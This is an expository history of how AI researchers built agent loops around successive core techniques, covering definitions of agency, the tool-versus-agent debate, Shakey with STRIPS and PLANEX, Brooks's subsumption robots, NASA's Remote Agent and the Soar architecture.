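# How each era of AI built agents around its core technique, from Shakey and Soar to computer-use agents

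## What turns an AI technique into an agent

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting to what it observes. A tool returns an answer, a score or a plan and leaves the action to a person or another program. Since the 1960s, researchers have repeatedly taken the leading technique of the day (logical planning, then production rules, neural networks and language models) and built a loop around it that acts toward a goal and observes the results. The method that does the main computation in such a system is its core technique. Agentization means building an agent loop around a core technique that could also run without one, or training the technique to run such a loop.

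Each era of AI has built agents around a very different technique, which suggests that AI tends toward agents whatever its starting point. Whether the history supports this claim depends a good deal on what counts as an agent, and researchers have never agreed on a definition.

### One planner, two uses

A route-planning program stores a map with a travel time for each stretch of road. Given a starting point and a destination, it searches for the route with the lowest total time. In one arrangement, it prints the directions and halts. A person does the driving, and if that person misses a turn or finds a bridge closed, the program gets no input about it.

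Now put the same planner inside a car that drives itself. The car's position and the state of the road ahead go in, the planner picks the next turn, the steering and the engine carry it out, and the new position goes in again. When the bridge is closed, the program marks that road as impassable and plans afresh from where the car stands. The search method is the same as before. The difference lies in the few lines around it:

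```
memory ← what is known at the start
repeat
    observation ← observe(world)
    memory ← update(memory, observation)
    if the goal is reached, or no option is left: stop
    action ← choose(goal, memory)      (the core technique)
    carry out action in the world
    memory ← update(memory, action)
```

The printing version has only one line, which calls the planner and displays the result.

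A system can have some parts of the loop without the rest, so we can compare systems from different decades by which parts they have. The six parts that matter for this comparison are a goal, actions that change something outside the program, feedback about what those actions did, steps the system chooses for itself, memory that lasts from one step to the next, and a stopping condition.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrated several of these with an automated taxi, which they considered somewhat beyond the technology of the time. At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The right choice depends on where the passenger wants to go, which a camera image can't show, so the taxi needs a goal. It also needs memory, because a safe lane change depends on where the cars in the next lane are, and those cars are out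 of view whenever the driver is not looking in the mirror.

The chapter also gives an example of action without feedback. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle keeps walking and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. A car that followed a printed list of turns without ever checking its position would likewise act toward a goal, but nothing it met on the road would change its actions.

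The loop itself has changed little in thirty years. Russell and Norvig's "skeleton agent" updates its memory with the latest observation, chooses the best action, records that action and returns it, while a separate program calls it again and again until a termination test succeeds. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agents built on language models, give the present-day version in symbols. At step *t* the world is in state *S*ₜ and the agent receives a partial observation *O*ₜ = Φ(*S*ₜ). It then updates its memory:

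*M*ₜ = μ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ, *Z*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁)

Here *Z*ₜ₋₁ is the reasoning from the previous step and *E*ₜ₋₁ is the feedback on the previous action. The language model produces new reasoning *Z*ₜ from *M*ₜ and *O*ₜ. A policy, meaning a rule or learned function that maps each situation to an action, then selects an action *A*ₜ based on that reasoning and the memory. The world moves to *S*ₜ₊₁ = Env(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ) and returns feedback *E*ₜ. The only substantive addition to the 1995 skeleton is the separate reasoning step before each action.

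Neither version includes the goal. Russell and Norvig left it out deliberately because, in their account, an outside observer measures success, and a program can score well without containing a statement of its goal. The 2026 formula also lacks a stopping condition, although the survey lists infinite loops among the field's open problems. The pseudocode above includes both because one can check what a system's choices aim at and when it halts.

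Systems choose their own steps to different degrees. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift in engineering practice toward designs in which developers fix the permitted sequence of stages, with points for human approval, and the model makes only the local decisions within each stage. Such a system has a loop, but its developers have partly chosen its steps in advance.

### Where the definitions disagree

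Researchers have argued over the word "agent" for as long as it has been popular. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. They also observe that mainstream AI researchers thought relatively little about building agents until the mid to late 1980s, so calling a 1960s robot an agent partly applies a later generation's vocabulary to it.

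Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is among the broadest. It covers anything an observer can regard as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or text on a screen. By this definition, a clock is a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. A calculator's square-root function is also an agent, since it perceives keystrokes and displays a number, and so is a program that labels satellite images, whose only action is to print a category. Russell and Norvig accepted these results because they meant the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an equally broad definition of an agent as something that acts in an environment. Its examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes, companies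 and countries.

This breadth is harmless in a textbook that uses one vocabulary for every design, but it makes the definition useless for a historical comparison. As Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, every program is an agent if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They compared about ten definitions then in circulation and suspected that each, including their own, had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They proposed that an autonomous agent belongs to an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it later senses.

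The last clause does the most to separate agents from other programs. A payroll program takes in hours and pays out wages, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because its output does not normally alter what it reads next, and because it stops after one run until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects the text as the writer types might pass. Both spell checkers can use the same core technique, looking words up in a dictionary.

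Wooldridge and Jennings instead defined a "weak" notion of agency by four properties: autonomy (the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions), reactivity (it responds in time to changes), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative toward goals) and social ability (it communicates with other agents in some kind of shared language). The social requirement suited a decade in which many researchers worked on multi-agent systems. Applied strictly, it would, strangely, exclude a robot that crosses a room without communicating with other agents.

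Wooldridge and Jennings's "strong" notion adds that people describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as belief, intention and obligation. Description alone is a poor test. They quote the AI researcher Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that we want it to. Shoham said this description gains us nothing, because we already understand the mechanism. By that standard, whether something is an agent depends partly on how much the observer knows about its workings.

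### Tool mode and agent mode

The contrast between agents and tools, as opposed to agents and mere programs, owes much to a dispute about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend an organisation devoted to those dangers. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them and displays the best, and which the user is free to ignore. (The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, which argues that competition and performance both push tools toward agency, dates Karnofsky's piece to May 2013. That cannot be right, because the piece carries an update from September 2012.)

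Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate from a fixed body of data *D* the action *A* that would maximise some parameter *P*. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent instead executes *A*. He argued that nearly all software keeps the calculation separate from what happens next, so programmers can choose either second step. He named Google Search and the chess engine Rybka among the systems that people use as tools. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, ran in agent mode on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

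This means the difference between a tool and an agent lies in what surrounds the core technique, as with the route planner. But Karnofsky's agent has no loop. A program that calculates one share purchase and places the order has followed his agent instructions exactly, without carrying out a series of actions or adjusting to anything.

The loop appears in an earlier exchange, held by telephone and email in May 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, argued that a system that only answers questions is inherently unstable, because anyone can connect it to a trivial "master" program with its own goal, which repeatedly asks the system for the best next move and carries it out. That master program is an agent loop, though Tallinn did not call it one. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it,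 and that doing so was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

Karnofsky and Tallinn both relied on the calculation being separable from the action. Karnofsky thought tools were feasible and safer because a developer could leave out the action. Tallinn worried that somebody would add it, since doing so takes little effort. They disagreed about whether developers and users who already had a good tool would find the loop worth adding.

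### Thermostats, chess engines and search engines

Set against the six parts of the loop, familiar systems fall at different points between tool and agent.

| System | Goal | Actions that change something | Feedback | Self-chosen steps | Memory across steps | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner printing directions | Fast route | None | None | None | None | Directions appear |
| Planner driving a car | Destination | Steering, braking | Position, road ahead | Each turn | Closed roads, progress | Car arrives |
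| Thermostat | Set temperature | Heating on or off | Room temperature | On or off, by a fixed rule | Almost none | Never |
| Chess engine, analysing | Best move in one position | None | None | None | None | Time runs out |
| Chess engine, playing | Winning | Moves on the board | Opponent's replies | Each move | Game so far | Game ends |
| Search engine | Relevant pages | None | None within a query | None | Little | Results appear |

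The thermostat is the classic borderline case of an agent. It acts, senses the effect and acts again, for years, without help. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that it meets their definition, though only among the simplest agents. It falls short on choice because it has only two possible actions, and the manufacturer decided in advance which temperatures trigger each one.

A chess engine can become an agent with no change to its core technique. Given a single position, it prints a move and an evaluation. When connected to a board, it makes its move, reads the reply and continues to the end of the game. In both uses it searches through thousands or millions of possible continuations, trying moves and evaluating each one. This internal search looks a little like an agent loop, and a loose definition would count it as one. The same definition would include Russell and Norvig's square-root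 program, which starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the error is tiny. That program has a goal, memory, a kind of feedback and a stopping condition, but its corrections alter only its own working figures. If the definition didn't require actions to change something outside the computation, most numerical programs would count as agents.

A search engine ranks pages and leaves the choice to the reader. This task is "episodic" in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning that the quality of each action depends only on the current episode, as in labelling one image after another. They note that an agent in an episodic environment does not need to think ahead. A chess game is not episodic, because each move changes what the next can achieve. Whether search counts as an agent also depends on which parts of the system are included. The crawler that gathers pages for the index follows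 the links it finds, and on its own it is much closer to an agent than the search box is.

The useful cases for a comparison across sixty years are systems whose core technique selects a series of steps, where each step has an effect outside the program that influences which step it selects next. This excludes clocks, calculators, payroll programs and systems that give only a single answer. A thermostat is a borderline case, but that matters little because no one would cite it as evidence that logical planning or language models tend to become agents.

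### A question with a possible answer

Convergence pressure is a force that leads developers with different starting points and techniques to build agents. If this force exists, agents should appear from unrelated starting points, including in research programmes whose members did not borrow the design from one another, and they should displace tools where both are available for the same job.

The second prediction is harder to meet. If Tallinn was right that the loop takes little effort to add, curiosity alone would lead researchers to build a few agents in every era. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if people who could have an agent kept choosing the tool and lost nothing by it.

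Three other explanations could account for the same history. Later designs may resemble earlier ones because their builders had read about them. The choice of examples may also create the pattern, since anyone who sets out to write a history of agents will find one in every decade and pass over the programs that only returned answers. Finally, the definition of "agent" may be too loose, since under a definition that covers a calculator, every technique produces agents as soon as someone runs it.

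## Robots that plan and robots that only react

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed between 1966 and 1972. Its programs took a goal, planned a series of actions, carried them out through the robot's motors and checked the results. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective that two of the builders helped to write, calls the robot the first mobile, intelligent robot and the first system to combine AI software with physical hardware.

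The January 1965 proposal that launched the project offered automata for "reconnaissance applications", but Charles Rosen, the project's driving force, wanted a test bed that would bring together the separate subfields of AI, including reasoning, planning, learning, vision and language. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for the work through contracts with the Air Force, NASA and the Army. A general who visited the laboratory asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on the robot.

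The Shakey project's first report, reprinted in part in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), set the objective of an automaton that could function by itself in realistic environments. SRI researchers wrote the planner STRIPS for the robot several years later, borrowing the program's search strategy from the older General Problem Solver. They wanted an agent first and built the planner because the agent needed one, rather than building an agent around a planner they already had.

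### Four layers of software

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a rangefinder, touch sensors called cat-whiskers and a bar for pushing boxes. It had no arm because the team wanted to keep the mechanics simple. A computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. The team completed a first version in 1969 and a much more capable one, with four layers of software, in 1971.

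The bottom layer consisted of low-level actions such as ROLL, TURN, PAN and TILT. In their 1971 report to NASA, *Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe how these worked. ROLL drove the robot forward a given number of feet but ended early if a whisker touched something. If the push bar met an object that would not move, the robot backed away six inches. When the motion ended, the program recorded the new position.

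Intermediate-level actions, such as pushing a box or going through a door, made up the next layer. The programmers wrote each one as a "Markov table", a list of conditions with an action beside each. The table for going through a door had five rows:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door, and the door is open | Drive through |
| The robot is near the door, and the door is open | Line up with the door |
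| The robot is near the door, and the door's state is unknown | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Stop and report failure |
| Anything else | Drive to a point near the door |

The program reads down the list to the first condition that holds, carries out the action beside it and starts again from the top. A robot on the far side of the room first drives to the door, then photographs it, then lines up and goes through. If it lines up badly, the first condition stays false and it lines up again. The program gives up when it is about to use the same row a fourth time, unless the programmer has set another limit.

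A table of this kind is already a small agent loop, with a goal, feedback and a stopping condition, but it works only for the one goal it was written for. The robot needs a planner for any task that takes several such actions in an order nobody has programmed.

### How STRIPS plans

STRIPS worked from a model of the robot's surroundings, written as statements in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic. For example, INROOM(ROBOT, RUNI) means that the robot is in room RUNI. The model for the 1971 experiments began with 170 statements, which Raphael and colleagues considered quite large compared with those of any earlier automatic problem solver.

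Each intermediate action had a matching description, called an operator, with three parts. The preconditions must be true before the action can start. The delete list names the statements that may no longer be true afterwards, and the add list names those that become true. The operator for blocking door *D* from inside room *R* with box *B* looks like this in ordinary words:

- Preconditions: the robot and *B* are both in *R*, *B* is pushable, and *D* leads out of *R* and is unblocked on that side.
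- Delete list: the old positions of the robot and *B*, whatever each was next to, and the statement that *D* is unblocked.
- Add list: *B* blocks *D*, and the robot is next to *B*.

If *S* is the set of statements in the model, an operator with delete list *D* and add list *A* produces the new model

*S*′ = (*S* − *D*) ∪ *A*

provided that the preconditions follow from *S*. Everything the operator does not mention carries over unchanged. This convention was STRIPS's answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves alone. As Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explained, an earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit statements that, for instance, a box stays where it is when the robot moves. It might then have to prove after every move that the box was still there.

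To make a plan, STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current model. If the proof fails, it looks for an operator whose add list would allow the proof to continue, and makes that operator's preconditions a new subgoal. It repeats this until it reaches an operator that can run immediately, then applies that operator to the model and works forward again. The robot stands still while STRIPS plans. The output is a list of actions. If the program stopped there, it would be a tool, like a route planner that prints directions.

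### Blocking a door with box 2

Raphael and colleagues worked through two tasks to show how the layers cooperate. In Task 1 a person types the instruction "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". RCLK is a room with a clock on the wall, and the door in question leads from it to the computer room. The robot starts two rooms away. Between it and the clock room lies the "mystery room", whose contents the model lists as unknown. The plan has five steps:

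1. Go to the door of the mystery room.
2. Go through it.
3. Go to the door between the mystery room and the clock room.
4. Go through it.
5. Push box 2 in front of the door to the computer room.

Before storing the plan, STRIPS replaces the particular rooms, doors and box with parameters. This gives a general plan for going from any room through a second into a third and blocking a door there.

During step 3 the experimenters put an extra box in front of the door to the clock room. Before crossing the mystery room, the robot takes a picture, and a vision program finds that the way is blocked, so step 3 can no longer succeed. Another program measures the obstacle, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, assuming ("perhaps optimistically", according to the report) that the robot can push it.

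Control then returns to PLANEX, the executive program in the top layer, which carries out plans and monitors them. PLANEX tries other rooms and doors in the general plan and finds a set that takes the robot from the mystery room through the computer room into the clock room, so STRIPS does not have to plan again. The robot enters the clock room through the door it has to block, goes to box 2, pushes it around another box and leaves it in front of the door.

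In Task 2, the robot has to clear the door that BOX3 is blocking. STRIPS reuses the first four steps of the stored plan to get the robot back into the mystery room, then adds one new action to push the box away.

The 1971 report describes all this as what the team expected from experiments it was still planning. Nilsson's technical note adds that the team later carried out the experiments for both tasks and recorded them on film and videotape. The note gives no count of attempts or failures, so although there is good evidence that the experiments took place, there is very little about how reliably the robot performed.

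### What PLANEX added to a printed plan

After every action, PLANEX had to determine which part of the plan was still useful. It used a grid called a "triangle table", which recorded the facts each step depended on and whether an earlier step supplied them. From this grid, PLANEX could find each step's "kernel", the set of facts that had to be true for the plan to work from that step onward.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, defined the kernels by working backwards from the goal. For a plan of *n* steps, let *G* be the facts that prove the goal, *P*ᵢ the facts that prove the preconditions of step *i*, and *A*ᵢ the facts that step *i* adds. Then

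*K*ₙ₊₁ = *G*

*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − *A*ᵢ)

Before step *i*, the model must contain everything that step *i* needs, plus everything that later steps or the goal need and step *i* will not supply.

After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first. If the last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, is true, the task is complete and the program halts. Otherwise it carries out the step corresponding to the first true kernel it finds. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

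*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) shows the effect with a two-step example. The robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2, so it plans to go through the door and then push the box back through it. Leaving aside fixed facts about doors and boxes, the kernel for the first step requires the robot to be in room 1 and the box in room 2, the kernel for the second requires both to be in room 2, and the final kernel requires the box to be in room 1. If the robot fails to get through the door, the first kernel is still true, so the robot tries again. If the model shows that the box is already in room 1, PLANEX stops without acting.

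Fikes illustrated the full range with a longer scenario, which he described as anticipated behavior rather than an actual run. The robot must push three boxes together, but its model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and lists a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unlisted one, so PLANEX repeats the step by another route. The robot then finds nothing at the expected place, takes a picture and corrects the model. The model now shows the first box already beside the second, so PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together. When the robot reaches the closed door, no kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room. After the detour, PLANEX returns to the original plan and carries out its last step.

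A simpler design would make a whole new plan after every action. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson acknowledged that this would remove many of the problems of execution, but they rejected it as too slow. Starting from scratch, STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes on each of four test problems, whose plans had four to seven steps. Reusing stored plans cut the slowest of these from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, and it let STRIPS find an eleven-step plan that it could not find without them. Much of PLANEX's design therefore served to avoid calls to a slow planner. With a fast enough planner, the basic loop in the route-planning example would be sufficient.

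Peter Hart, one of the builders, wrote in the 2017 retrospective that a "chasm" separates planning for a physical robot from planning in a program that only has to print its plan. He helped develop PLANEX, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the recoveries described above support his claim, because each depends on information that became available only after the plan was complete.

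PLANEX could miss changes that the robot didn't make, however. It tested its kernels against the model, which changed only when one of the robot's own actions updated it, for instance after the robot took a picture or bumped into something. If somebody moved a box in another room, PLANEX kept using the old position until the robot got there.

The Shakey project ended in 1972. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the team still had many ideas, but DARPA had shifted its support from robotics to knowledge-based systems and speech understanding. They also concede that Shakey's abilities fell short of the project's original goals. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, guessed that the robot had travelled less than a kilometre in its working life. Its planning rules and its route-finding algorithm, A*, remained in use much longer, often in programs that only return a plan or a route.

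### Brooks takes out the planner

Shakey's builders adapted its surroundings to its abilities. They painted the boxes plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and fitted dark baseboards so the camera could find the bottom of the walls. They also built the model on the assumption that unknown objects could appear only in the mystery room.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that such arrangements concealed the real problem. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the difficult part is deciding what matters in a messy scene, and that researchers do this themselves when they reduce the world to a short list of facts for a planner. The program then only has to search through tidy symbols. He also objected to the usual practice of dividing a robot's software into a chain of perception, modelling,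 planning and execution, because the robot can do nothing until every link works, and the world may have changed by the time a plan is ready. He proposed leaving out the central model and having the robot get information directly from its sensors whenever it was needed.

Brooks had set out the design, called the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Shakey's layers passed work downwards, from the plan to the intermediate actions and on to the motors. In a subsumption robot, each layer connects sensors to motors by itself and produces a complete behaviour. The layers run at the same time, and each consists of simple modules that exchange short messages. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a lower layer's module and replace it with its own, or inhibit a message on its way out.

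Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects. Its control system had three layers:

- The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. One module stopped it when something was directly ahead. Another treated every nearby object as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces and turned the robot in the resulting direction.
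- The middle layer made it wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picked a new random heading, combined this with the repulsive forces and replaced the lowest layer's steering commands with the result. The emergency stop kept working.
- The top layer made it explore. It looked for a distant place that seemed reachable and steered towards it, replacing the random headings, and it used measurements of the robot's own movement to correct the course after each detour around an obstacle.

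With only its lowest layer running, Allen would stand in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move away. As the person came closer, the sonar distances shrank, which increased the computed forces and made the wheels turn. The program never recorded that a person had entered, so it had no outdated statement to delete when the person left.

Allen had no planner or symbolic model of the world, but it still ran a loop of sensing and acting. The loop was faster than Shakey's because no long computation came between a sensor reading and a movement. Allen handled goals, another part of the agent loop, less well. Each layer's purpose was in the designer's mind and in how the modules fitted together, so users had no goal statement they could replace. A user could give Shakey a new task by typing it in, within the limits of the system's operators. To make Allen block a particular door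 with a particular box, its builders would have had to design at least one new layer.

The two designs also had more in common than one would expect from the argument between their supporters. Shakey's Markov tables already selected actions by checking conditions in order, without using a plan. In the 1990s Nilsson, who had helped to create STRIPS, developed this idea into teleo-reactive programs. As Kuipers and colleagues explain, such a program continues an action only while its condition is the first true one in the list, and switches as soon as that changes. Although Nilsson and Brooks disagreed about how much a robot should work out in advance, both accepted that it should keep sensing while it acted.

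Their agreement is weak evidence of a general tendency to build agents, since both were building robots, and a mobile robot that never acts has little use. Cases where people already had a workable way to keep the program's output separate from the action are better evidence.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

To control a spacecraft, engineers on the ground normally write a sequence of commands with exact times, check it and transmit it, and the spacecraft carries it out. If something unexpected happens, the spacecraft usually enters a safe state and waits for instructions. This works, but it takes a lot of staff time, and radio signals take minutes or hours to reach distant probes.

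In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent take over much of this work on Deep Space 1, a probe that it had launched the previous October to test new technology. Kuipers and colleagues list it among the later systems with layered control like Shakey's, though it was far more complex. Bernard and colleagues described the flight in *Spacecraft Autonomy Flight Experience* (1999). The ground team sent goals instead of detailed commands, and three components worked on them:

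- A planner turned the goals into a schedule of activities that respected limits on time and power.
- An executive carried out the schedule, breaking each activity into commands and reacting when one failed.
- A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's hardware, worked out which component had most likely failed and suggested a repair.

The executive did roughly what PLANEX did on Shakey. Livingstone had no real counterpart there, because Shakey's programs could detect that an action had failed but could not trace the failure to a faulty part. Like Brooks's robots, Remote Agent could respond to events at once, because its executive did not have to wait for the planner.

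Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera and the spacecraft's orientation to thrust on schedule and photograph asteroids for navigation. The team simulated faults to test its responses. In one, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. After attempts to switch it off failed, the executive requested a new schedule from the planner that allowed for the camera staying on. In others, a sensor gave false readings and a thruster appeared to be stuck shut.

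The experiment began on 17 May. The next day the ion engine kept running after the schedule required it to stop, and the ground team suspended the experiment. A timing error in the executive had left processes waiting for one another indefinitely. The error depended on such an unlikely coincidence of events that ground tests had not revealed it. The team judged it unlikely to happen again, and on 21 May ran a shorter scenario of about six hours, which met the remaining objectives. Remote Agent had controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of a single week, after which the spacecraft returned to command sequences from the ground.

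Livingstone could not have diagnosed the one real failure, because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware and the fault was in Remote Agent's own code. Engineers on the ground noticed that the engine was still running.

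## Soar and the cognitive architectures

Shakey and Remote Agent each had one program that made plans and another that carried them out. Soar does both jobs with a single mechanism built from if-then rules. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, began work on it around 1980 with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes to which programmers add the knowledge each task requires.

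For most of the 1980s Soar worked on problems entirely inside the computer. Its developers then connected it to a camera and a robot arm, and later to simulated aircraft, while keeping the same basic way of making decisions. We can therefore compare the same core technique before and after it gained a full agent loop.

### Rules and operators

A production rule has an "if" part, which lists conditions, and a "then" part, which gives the action to take when they hold. For example, a rule in Soar's online manual suggests moving one block onto another if there are two blocks on the table. A program called a rule interpreter runs the rules and keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory. A traditional interpreter compares every rule's conditions with this description, picks one rule that matches, performs its action and starts again. Many of the expert systems that companies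 used in the 1980s ran on such interpreters.

Such an interpreter already runs in a loop, but if its rules change only working memory, it is no more an agent than the square-root program that keeps correcting its own estimate.

In a traditional rule-based system, each rule is itself a possible action, so its conditions have to contain everything the program knows about when to take that action. Soar separates rules from actions. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) explains that a Soar rule works like an item in long-term memory, which the program retrieves whenever the rule's conditions hold. All the matching rules fire at once, so Soar has to choose only between operators, which are actions such as moving a block or adding two numbers. Some rules propose operators, others compare the proposals, and others carry out the operator that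 Soar selects. STRIPS used the word "operator" in much the same sense, and both programs took ideas from the General Problem Solver, which Newell had helped to write in the 1950s.

### One pass through the decision cycle

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the cycle in its recent form, often using the example of a robot that has to pick up an object:

1. **Input.** Sensor readings enter working memory, along with anything the program has retrieved from its long-term memories.
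2. **Elaboration.** Rules add conclusions that follow from the facts already there. One rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away.
3. **Proposal.** Rules suggest operators that suit the situation. If the robot is lined up with the object but not yet close enough, and nothing is in the way, a rule proposes moving forward.
4. **Preferences.** Rules compare the proposals and record, for instance, that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one. A preference can also be a number that estimates future reward, which Soar adjusts with experience.
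5. **Selection.** When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects a single operator. It uses only the preferences, so the same procedure works for robots, puzzles and arithmetic.
6. **Application.** Rules carry out the selected operator. For the robot, one writes a "move forward" command into the part of working memory reserved for the motors.
7. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the motors, and the cycle begins again.

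Steps 2 to 4 overlap in practice, because each rule fires as soon as its conditions hold.

Soar keeps a proposal only while the conditions that produced it hold. If somebody steps in front of the robot, the path is no longer clear, and Soar withdraws the proposal to move forward. PLANEX, the program that monitored Shakey's plans, made a comparable check after each action, whereas Soar builds the check into every proposal. Soar can still act on outdated information, because changes that an operator makes to working memory remain after the rule that made them stops matching. A program that records where it left a box will keep using that position until a sensor reading or another rule corrects it.

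A Soar program can state its goal in working memory or leave it implicit in a rule. In the manual's example program, which builds a tower of three blocks, the goal is implicit in one rule that recognises the finished tower and halts the run.

### When two operators tie

Sometimes the preferences do not settle which operator to select. Soar then reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the same decision cycle runs with the goal of resolving the impasse. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, work through an example in which Soar models an inexperienced baseball pitcher. Two of its rules propose pitches:

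- If the batter is not out, propose a curve ball.
- If the batter is not out and is left-handed, propose a fast ball.

The batter is left-handed, so Soar proposes both pitches. No rule prefers either one, so they tie. In the substate, a rule written for this situation starts a search for memories of past games. At first the substate contains only the two tied pitches. Operators then copy in facts about the present game, one at a time and in random order. The facts about the batter retrieve nothing by themselves. When Soar adds that the weather is windy, all the conditions of a stored memory are met, and Soar retrieves it. In that game, a fast ball to a left-handed batter on a windy day led to a home run, about the worst result for a pitcher. Another rule now prefers the pitch that did not lead to the home run. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects the curve ball and discards the substate.

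Soar also stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk:

```
if    the task is pitching
      and both a curve ball and a fast ball are proposed
      and the batter is left-handed
      and the weather is windy
then  prefer the curve ball
```

To find a chunk's conditions, Soar traces back through the rules that led to the preference and keeps only the facts that were in working memory before the impasse. The batter's name did not affect the result, so the chunk leaves it out. When those conditions hold again, the chunk fires along with the other rules and no tie occurs.

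One home run is poor evidence about how to pitch in the wind, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the chunk may fire in situations where its preference is wrong. Chunking saves the conclusion of the reasoning without testing the reasoning itself. Laird reports that a newer version ensures that each chunk is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but this doesn't help if that reasoning was weak.

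Rosenbloom and colleagues tried chunking on multi-column subtraction problems, such as 22 − 3. They gave Soar nine simple operators, including writing a digit, borrowing and moving one column to the left, and made every operator a candidate at every step. At first, Soar met ties between operators throughout the problem, and resolved them by simulating an operator to see whether it led towards an answer. After learning one or two chunks per operator about when to use it, Soar solved every problem that had a positive answer. But the program's test for success checked only that each column contained an answer, so the researchers advised Soar which operators to evaluate first to make sure that the first answer it found was correct.

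STRIPS saved whole plans for reuse, whereas Soar stores each decision as a separate rule and can therefore reuse one without the rest.

An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rules that carry it out immediately. This last kind of impasse lets Soar divide large tasks into smaller ones. An operator for moving a block, for example, leads to a substate with operators for picking the block up and putting it down, which lead to further substates with operators that control the gripper. When operators tie, Soar usually looks ahead. Of the 55 default rules that Rosenbloom and colleagues describe, 33 set up this kind of search. Soar therefore has no separate planner. It plans when its rules do not determine what to do next, and the chunks it learns reduce the need to plan in similar situations.

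Planning in a substate doesn't stop Soar from receiving new input. Laird describes a robot that is building a tower and cannot decide which of several blocks to move. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, only one proposal remains, so the tie disappears and Soar drops the substate. STRIPS could not respond to such a change until it had finished its plan.

### From puzzles to a robot arm

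Soar has existed as a program since mid-1982, but none of its early tasks required it to act outside the computer. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, list the eight puzzle (sliding numbered tiles around a small board), the Tower of Hanoi, syllogisms and several expert-system tasks. They include interaction with an external task environment among the major aspects "still missing".

The largest of the expert-system tasks was R1-Soar (1985), which rebuilt part of R1, a program of about 3,300 rules that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX and PDP-11 computers. R1-Soar treated configuring a computer as one large operator and divided it into smaller tasks, each with its own set of operators. If it lacked the knowledge to choose between operators, it could search for an answer and learn chunks from the search. The developers stopped after reproducing about 25% of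 R1's functions because they thought this showed they could reproduce the rest. They may well have been right, but they didn't test it.

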